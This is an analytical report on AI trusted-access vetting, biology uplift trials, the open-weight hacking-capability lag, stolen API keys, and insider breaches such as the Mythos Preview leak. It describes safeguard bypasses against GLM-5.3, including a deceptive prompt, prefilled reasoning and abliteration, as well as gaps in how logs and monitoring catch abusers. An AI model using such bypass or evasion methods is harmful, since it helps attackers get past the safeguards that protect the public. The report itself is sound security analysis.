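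Vetting helps less if a malicious user can obtain other people's identities. GTG-50020 used automation to pass identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces, and kept the verified accounts for later. It also set up fake verification pages that passed victims' details to the real ones. After a victim completed the genuine check, GTG-50020 took over the verified session. These were other companies' checks, but AI developers' checks may be vulnerable to the same methods.

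With an identity check, opening a new account requires somebody's identity rather than just an email address. This is a serious obstacle for an amateur but a smaller one for a criminal who already deals in stolen documents. The check also covers only one company, so a user banned by one developer can try another unless the two share information, as Anthropic says it did in several of these cases.

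### What a novice gains in a laboratory

The value of excluding these users also depends on how much AI would help them, known as uplift. The evidence on uplift is better for biology than for hacking because researchers have run controlled trials in biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work. This uncertainty motivated the largest trial, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

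In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

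Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

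AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

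Applying the estimates for the core sequence to the 6.6% who succeeded without AI gives the uplift in percentage points.

| Estimated effect of AI | Would complete the sequence with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Low end: 0.69 times | 4.5% | −2.0 percentage points |
| Central estimate: 1.32 times | 8.7% | 2.1 percentage points |
| High end: 2.35 times | 15.5% | 8.9 percentage points |

On the central estimate, keeping novices away from the model would stop about two of every 100 who tried from completing the sequence. At the low end of the range, it would stop none. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied, and turn separate exercises into one project. These extra requirements probably lower both the chance of success, with or without AI, and the number of percentage points AI adds to it, unless the model is especially good at helping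 people obtain what they need.

Other features of the trial could have caused it to understate uplift. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and two in five never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practised users might have benefited more from the same models, although the heavier users in this trial were no more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models also ran without their safety filters, so the trial did not test how well those filters would have stopped anyone.

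AI helped novices far more when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biological experience difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9 times), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, with ten people doing all the written and multiple-choice questions, but an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

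The two results are compatible if AI is better at supplying knowledge than at teaching manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. If so, someone who already has the manual skill could gain more from a model than a novice would.

These trials mostly tested models from mid-2025, and today's are more capable. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can now do some biological design work on their own, which lets a wider range of people use specialised tools. Experts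 can also test many more designs, so it isn't clear that novices gain the most.

### How much exclusion prevents

In hacking, there is a fairly strong case that vetting keeps low-resource actors out of the upper tiers. Few amateurs could assemble the evidence of authorised work, and Anthropic's test of its tiers suggests that those who fail vetting lose a great deal of help. A novice needs little skill to benefit when the model performs the operation. An amateur may well get into the lower tiers, but gains much less there.

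The size of the benefit is less certain. The evidence that amateurs gain a lot from hacking models comes from case reports and tests of models working alone, which are weaker evidence than a trial with a comparison group. The modelling study of cyberattacks described earlier did not find that low-level attackers consistently gain more than high-level ones. Exclusion also achieves little against an amateur who can download a comparable model or use someone else's access, as the French-speaking hacktivist did for a month with stolen keys.

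In biology, vetting could probably keep out most complete novices, but the trial evidence suggests that with 2025 models, excluding each one would have prevented little harm. Vetting may still be worthwhile, because a small reduction in the chance of an epidemic can outweigh a large reduction in the chance of data theft. Newer models could also provide much more uplift than Hong and colleagues measured.

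All five of Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists, not amateurs. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, calling such cases "incredibly nuanced". The same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon, so a filter often cannot distinguish the two purposes from the request alone. Anthropic concludes that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Its reasoning depends much more on knowing who the trained users are and where they work than on keeping amateurs out.

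## How long does exclusion matter when other models catch up?

A rejected user loses only the uplift the restricted model offers over the alternatives still available to them. That uplift shrinks as the alternatives improve, so exclusion from any particular model matters for a limited time.

An access programme can keep rejected users some distance behind the best models while the harm they can do keeps growing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a small gang's attacks succeed 4% of the time with the best freely available model and would succeed 10% of the time with a restricted one. Excluding the gang keeps its success rate six percentage points lower. Six months later, somebody releases a free model as good as the restricted one, and the exclusion no longer achieves anything. By then the developer may have a newer model that would give the gang a 15% success rate, so excluding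 the gang from that model keeps its rate five points lower. But the gang now succeeds 10% of the time, more than twice its original rate.

Actors excluded from a limited deployment may be able to use a commercial model that anyone can buy. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, and OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 through its API on 23 April, according to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, had found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

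A rejected user who bought GPT-5.5 did not get all of this ability, because OpenAI sold it with safeguards. GPT-5.5 was also well behind Mythos Preview at developing exploits, according to a June 2026 Epoch AI essay summarised on jc-aiwiki. An open-weight model is a more complete substitute for an attacker, because they can remove its safeguards and use it without being monitored.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

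Researchers can measure the lag by matching a new open-weight model with an older closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) that performs about as well. The lag is the time between the two releases.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates for both general ability and hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, as does a Lyptus Research estimate reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

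| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI based its range for 2026 on two tests of DeepSeek's V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June. The first test had 70 short tasks, some suited to a novice and some to a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost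 seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second test because it has fewer long tests than short ones, and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than poor hacking.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, however, GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)). The lag therefore depends partly on which part of an attacker's work the test covers.

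The estimates could be wrong in either direction. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the real gap is almost twice what the public ones show. If that applied to Epoch's general estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months.

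An average lag is also a poor guide to how long an unusually large lead will last. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In June 2026 Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

### Did GLM-5.3 catch up with Mythos Preview?

One such model may have arrived before that window opened. On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Selected partners got the model first, and Z.ai said that only verified users would get its most sensitive cybersecurity functions. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters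 that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

Z.ai released the weights later that month, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. After that, Z.ai could vet only the people who used the model through its own service.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's assessment of the model, published at the end of September, concluded that malicious actors now had access to models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in a component of Google Chrome. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari,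 2026). The difference could easily be due to chance.

On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). GLM-5.3 therefore came close to Mythos Preview, while the other two remained well behind. A joint British and American evaluation also found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, although it beat GLM-5.2.

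Epoch's October estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion. It puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Counting back from GLM-5.3's August release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both results could be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at writing exploits but weaker at other kinds of hacking. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress the danger of free models, because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. CAISI sells no competing model, and it also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI's judgment supports the claim that GLM-5.3 is strong, but not that it equals Mythos Preview.

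The evidence about its safeguards is clearer. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. A deceptive prompt worked 64% of the time, and writing the beginning of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time. They also altered the weights to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration. The altered model refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal tasks.

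Downloading a model is easier than running it, however. Tom's Hardware points out that an altered GLM-5.3 needs enormous computing power to run at a useful speed. Few amateurs have that much. In 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year, so someone limited to a home computer may face a longer lag than the table suggests.

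Renting computing power removes much of this obstacle, and a smaller model may be enough. Given public information about two flaws, one of them in Chrome, GLM-5.3-Flash combined them into a working exploit in eight hours. The work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and took 20 minutes of human attention. That attention came from Anthropic's researchers, though, and an amateur would presumably need longer to set the task and recognise a useful result.

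### What attackers use

In October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a hacking group linked to China, had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the group worked mainly with a DeepSeek model. CrowdStrike counted about 140 targets as compromised, some with only moderate confidence. In nine cases, it confirmed what the attackers did after breaking in. A human operator gave instructions throughout. The system could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person typically manages up to 40.

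Vapor Panda connected DeepSeek to ARTEX, a free program that gives a model hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also use models from Anthropic and OpenAI (iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*). An attacker who loses access to one model can therefore switch to another. Smaller operators have used ARTEX too. Google's researchers have seen extortion gangs using it since late August, and CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China was probably behind an ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial institutions.

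Better substitutes than DeepSeek's models exist, but price and permissiveness seem to matter more to hackers than capability. In AISI's simulated network, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it came out. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said Chinese hackers liked DeepSeek for its low cost and lax safeguards. It had recorded no incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for them (NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*).

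Zhuo, Ding and colleagues offer an economic reason for this preference in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). A criminal who wants money can attack thousands of organisations and profit from the few attempts that succeed, as long as each failure costs almost nothing. A cheap model that usually fails may serve him better than an expensive one that usually works.

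For attacks of this sort, exclusion from Mythos Preview may never have mattered much, because a good enough model was already freely available. Exclusion matters more for attacks that need a new exploit against well-defended software, where the weaker open-weight models still score zero on Anthropic's harder test. TeamT5's observation suggests that attackers do not all switch to the strongest open-weight model as soon as it appears, so the protection that exclusion provides may fade over some months after a rival's release.

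Skilled criminals seem to be moving towards open-weight models. The security firm Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and saw mentions of models such as GLM and DeepSeek climb sharply (Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*). Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they comply with requests, and some removed the safeguards themselves. Bitsight counted conversations rather than attacks. The biggest AI topic remained how to trick models into ignoring their safety rules, so many forum members presumably still wanted to use closed models.

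### Could the lag get longer?

Developers of open-weight models can choose to stop closing the gap, at least in the models they release. In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported in the Business Standard that Chinese companies were reducing their models' offensive abilities. Tencent cut back the hacking functions of Hy4 before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model, part of one of the world's most downloaded series.

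In October, China's Ministry of Commerce also proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials deem "world-leading". If the government adopts the ban and interprets it broadly, the strongest Chinese models might reach foreign attackers much later, or never. Past lags would then be a poor guide to future ones, because the leading open-weight models in the estimates above are all Chinese.

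It is less clear how much developers can achieve by removing offensive ability while still releasing the weights. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of training made misuse harder but that no method could eliminate the risk. Zhuo and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that many attacks depend on general reasoning about software, which a model can do even if its training data contained no exploits. On this view, developers will have trouble building a model that is good at programming but bad at hacking. Withholding the weights avoids this problem, provided nobody steals or copies the model.

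None of these restrictions can recall GLM-5.3, so they can only delay access to something better.

### What the delay buys

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that access controls fail once comparable models are widely available. They still want to confine AI systems trained for attack to audited test environments, so that defenders can learn from them before adversaries build their own. AISI also describes the lag before other models catch up as time to prepare. Even a temporary advantage is valuable if defenders use it to make lasting changes.

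Repairing vulnerable software is the main change that lasts after other models catch up. By June 2026, the partners in Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's announcement does not say how many they had repaired, and it describes checking, disclosing and patching the flaws as the bottleneck. The number found is a poor measure of what the head start achieved, because someone else with a capable model could still exploit any flaw that has not been repaired.

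Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 flaws that attackers will also find as soon as they have an equal model. If attackers need five months to get one and defenders repair 100 flaws a month, 500 flaws will remain when attackers catch up. Another month of delay would let defenders repair 100 more, but doubling the repair rate would let them repair all 1,000 within the original five months. Funding faster patching could therefore help more than stricter vetting.

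A well-staffed organisation can fix security bugs quickly. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 in its Firefox browser in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Restricted access is only part of the explanation. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives two reasons for the change: more capable models and the company's better techniques for directing them and filtering their results. With those techniques, a public model would presumably have found some of the bugs. The Epoch essay summarised on jc-aiwiki raises a similar doubt about Glasswing as a whole, because spending on finding flaws surged at the same time as the model improved.

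Excluded defenders can also benefit when open-weight models catch up. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

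Hospitals often have trouble installing patches that already exist. Attackers can study a published patch to learn what it fixes, then attack computers that don't yet have it. Few people used to have the expertise to do this. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them without human help. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

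GLM-5.3 has made some of this ability available to anyone who can pay for the computing. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the model had turned Firefox fixes into exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes in its code but had not yet sent users the update, so even someone who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for a time. Users had more time to install fixes made before such a model was public, and a count of patches would miss this benefit of the delay. A hospital that installs updates once a month could now remain open to attack for weeks after the software's maker has fixed a flaw.

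## Does vetting stop insiders and people using someone else's access?

Vetting gives little protection against insiders, or against outsiders who use someone else's access. A reviewer judges applicants once, when they apply, but the harm can come from whoever has the access months later. Someone who fails vetting doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model to match the restricted one if they can borrow, buy or steal access that a developer has already granted.

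An insider is someone with legitimate access through a job at the developer, a contractor or an approved customer. An outsider with stolen credentials has no legitimate access, but shows up in the developer's systems under the same account. Vetting fails in four cases, each for a different reason.

| Who misuses the access | Why vetting may miss them |
|---|---|
| A malicious employee of the developer | They never apply to the programme, because their job gives them access |
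| A malicious employee of a customer or contractor | The developer approved the organisation, and the organisation chose the employee |
| A qualified person with harmful aims | Their credentials are genuine and say nothing about their aims |
| An outsider with stolen credentials | The developer checked the real owner of the account |

### The Mythos Preview breach

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and a handful of unauthorized users gained access to it the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. The users belonged to a private Discord channel that gathers information about unreleased models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s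 restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group got in by combining that person's access with information from an earlier data leak at another company. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and that Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. The harmless tasks are only weak evidence of good intentions, because simple requests were also less likely to attract Anthropic's attention.

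These were users with little money or organisation, the kind vetting is best at excluding. They still got in within a day through one contractor's access. The contractor was a supplier to Anthropic, so Project Glasswing's checks on its partners had no bearing on the breach.

Anthropic first said that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. It probably gave its conclusion in an August risk report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). After a tip from outside the company in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which hire people to write and rate answers for training models, had exploited a flaw to get an API key. An API key is a code that identifies a paying customer's programs to the developer.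 The contractors then used models outside their assigned work, and they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

The Next Web does not connect this incident with the Discord group. The month and the vendor's involvement match, and the length of the exposure matches the 14 days between Anthropic's announcement and Bloomberg's story. However, Bloomberg describes a contractor helping people outside the firm, while the risk report mentions only contractors.

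Anthropic found that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or entered its core networks. It contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. By then the exposure had lasted more than 200 times as long as the response, and Anthropic had learned of it from a tip rather than its own monitoring. A criminal who used the model to attack companies might have set off an alarm sooner than people building websites. But Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological requests were not running on this route, so a user with worse aims would have met fewer obstacles than an ordinary customer.

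### When someone else does the vetting

The same risk report describes a larger gap in Anthropic's control over its contractors. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people working through outside vendors exchanged about 133 million messages with its models while the biological filters were mistakenly off. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people. Many vendors could not have screened out even the attackers in Anthropic's lower risk category, which covers known rather than new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

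Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything these users had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Most of the rest came from exercises in which contractors tried to provoke harmful answers, and 62 came from neither group. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 from the contractor exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that misuse was rare, but weaker evidence about careful attackers. Because staff read only a small sample of the exercise transcripts, an attacker could have taken a job provoking harmful answers and hidden real questions among the assigned ones.

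Approved customers present a similar problem, since the developer largely leaves each organisation to vet its own users. A bank, for example, can usually do this better than the developer could, because managers know the staff and their work. But some organisations vet their users better than others, and a developer can seldom tell which ones from an application form.

### How the risk grows with the number of users

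David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought the Mythos leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners probably had access, and he expected each person added to make a leak more likely (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how fast the chance grows. Suppose a programme has 200 member organisations with 20 users each, and each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of abusing the access or letting it leak. With 4,000 users, the chance of at least one case in a year is

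1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^4,000 ≈ 33%.

| Organisations | Users in each | Total users | Chance of at least one case in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 33% |
| 200 | 75 | 15,000 | 78% |

The last row uses the maximum number of users Anthropic allows per organisation in its Red Team tier. The two rows with 1,000 users have the same risk, although one programme serves four times as many organisations. A developer worried about leaks can therefore limit seats at each organisation before turning any away.

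The calculation unrealistically assumes that all users are equally risky and that one person's behaviour doesn't affect another's. Suppose one of the 50 organisations in the first row is careless, and each of its 20 users has a 1 in 100 chance of abuse or leakage. The chance of at least one case then rises from about 10% to 26%. Removing that organisation, or making it more careful, would reduce the risk far more than removing any one of the other 49.

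Anthropic's vendors provide a rough check on the invented rate of 1 in 10,000. If "a few" contractors means three, and they belonged to the group of 50,000, then about 1 in 17,000 are known to have abused their access in eleven months, which is the same order of magnitude. But this estimate rests on a single incident, in which the people presumably acted together, and it leaves out any abuse Anthropic never discovered. Staff at a vetted bank or software company may also behave quite differently from casual data labellers.

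The calculation also counts cases that cause no damage, such as the Discord group or an employee who uses a restricted model to finish some homework. To estimate harm from the 33% chance of a case, a developer would have to know what share of cases involve someone who wants to attack something and has time to do it before anyone notices.

### Scientists with genuine credentials

In biology, the most dangerous user may be the one with the strongest application for access. Anthropic does not claim that any of the working scientists in its September 2026 threat report intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

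One researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The work took place at a credible institution that probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic's filters blocked such requests on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. Another scientist had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters didn't block the request. The proposed research aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system.

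A reviewer who looked only at training, publications and laboratory facilities might well have approved these people. A fuller check would probably have rejected most of them, because they had disguised their location to use Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and some had ties to state or military programmes. The cases therefore support checking institutions more than checking qualifications. They are less useful for judging whether vetting would stop an equally skilled scientist who works at a respected university in a permitted country and secretly wants to do harm.

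Even an applicant's honest account of the work may be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so a developer who interviewed them would have heard sincere answers. Information about who paid for the work and what happened to the results might have revealed its purpose, but individual applicants may not have that information.

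The best-known case of suspected misuse by a qualified scientist is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, prepared and posted them alone. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines and had authorised access to the bacteria. If the FBI was right, he already had the skills, equipment and material he needed, and every check on his professional standing would have favoured him.

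Whether Ivins sent the letters remains in dispute. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the science alone could not establish where the spores in the letters came from. The case is stronger evidence that an insider had the opportunity to carry out the attack than that Ivins did so.

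A panel of behavioural experts who reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records after his death concluded that his history should have barred him from a security clearance and that the Army could have found it by looking. This suggests that deeper vetting, repeated during a person's career, can catch some of the people a single check misses. But in an AI access programme, a rule strict enough to exclude Ivins would exclude many harmless scientists too, because most people with a troubled psychiatric history never hurt anyone. A developer also has much less right than an army to read its customers' medical records.

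### Employees of the developer

A developer's own staff never go through the access programme. Those who build the model, run it or set its safeguards could do things that no customer can, such as turning off a filter or copying the weights.

Linwei Ding's case shows how long an employee can abuse such a position. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. US prosecutors said that from May 2022 he uploaded hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The files described hardware and software for training models and did not include model weights, but Ding took them using the access his job gave him.

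According to the indictment, these uploads continued for about a year without Google noticing. In early December 2023, Google detected some newer uploads, and an investigator questioned Ding about them. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investors' event in Beijing. Google searched his past network activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads in evidence it had held all along. The indictment also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it appear that he was at work when he was in China. Badge readers and AI developers' login pages both check the credential rather than who is using it.

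### The trade in stolen keys

An outsider can steal a credential without an insider's help. API keys are especially convenient to steal because a program can use one without anyone entering a password or proving their identity. Customers often accidentally leave keys in public code, websites and mobile apps, where criminals continuously search for them.

Bitsight found a seller on a restricted criminal forum offering MONST3R-AI, a tool that searches for weaknesses in other people's computers. According to Help Net Security, a buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets, and the owners of the keys pay for the attack. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify that figure, but thought the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were real.

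Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a company and moved their own AI work onto its keys. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The hacktivist who targeted European political parties rotated stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Anthropic says a stolen key gives a thief something to sell, computing power at somebody else's expense, and cover, since the activity appears to come from the owner.

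People using someone else's access undermine vetting most by hiding behind that customer's identity. Identity checks help a developer ban a malicious user and keep them out, but if the user has stolen a hospital's key, the ban falls on the hospital, and the thief can switch to another key the same day. The hospital's good record may also make the developer slower to suspect the account.

So far, this trade seems to have weakened bans more than it has given people access to restricted models. The hacking operations in Anthropic's report that ran on stolen keys used generally available models. A key gives only its owner's permissions, and few customers are in the upper access tiers, so a thief who collects keys at random will seldom find one that opens a restricted model.

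However, Anthropic says that some groups deliberately target AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes to reach restricted models. GTG-50020, the extortionist, failed to reach an unreleased Claude model but tricked one vendor's automated test system into revealing its keys for several developers' models. As developers restrict more of their best models, approved accounts will presumably become more valuable to thieves.

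### Controls that work after approval

The controls that address insiders and thieves limit what an account can do, whoever is using it. The simplest is narrow permissions. Data labellers, for example, need access only to the models they are rating. If the key in the April incident had worked only for assigned models, the contractors could not have used it to reach Mythos Preview, even after stealing it. Narrow permissions help much less when the job requires the same capabilities or materials that someone could use to cause harm. A penetration tester has to be able to write exploits, and Ivins needed anthrax to work on anthrax vaccines.

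Phishing-resistant login, which Anthropic's upper tiers already require, ties an account to a physical device or a passkey that responds only to the genuine website. A criminal who lures an employee to a fake login page gets nothing that works elsewhere. This does not protect API keys, which programs use without logging in. It also fails if the criminal controls the employee's computer after login. Anthropic describes a criminal group that advertised discounted access to leading models and infected its customers' machines with software that copied their keys and active sessions. When a victim reset a stolen credential, the software sent the group the new one.

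A developer can make stolen credentials less useful by having them expire quickly or work only from approved networks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, Anthropic requires staff with privileged cloud accounts to prove their identity again every hour and rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. It also requires a second person's approval before anyone gets access to model weights. Requiring a second approver is one of the few measures that directly obstruct a malicious employee, who must then deceive or recruit a colleague. It would be too slow for every request a customer sends to a model, so it suits rare and serious actions such as copying weights or switching off a filter.

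Logging covers ordinary use. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer who owned it. It says it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. A request to list a company's servers looks routine when the company's own key sends it, but not if it comes at three in the morning and is followed by a bulk download of staff records. Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

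Many customers don't want a developer to keep their data, because the records can contain trade secrets or patients' details. Misusers want this too. The operator of the covert platform for life scientists, whom Anthropic banned in May 2026, used a service with no data retention to hide what its customers were asking. In September Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Automated monitoring can presumably stop a pattern it recognises at the time. But without retained data, investigators who become suspicious later will have less to examine, and Google caught Ding by examining records after it became suspicious.

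Logs also help only if somebody reads them. At Fort Detrick, door records showed Ivins working alone in the laboratory at night in the weeks before the letters. The FBI treated this as important evidence years later, but at the time a scientist working late was no cause for alarm. A developer that investigated every unusual session would face the same problem as one that vets applicants, because nearly everyone it questioned would be honest.

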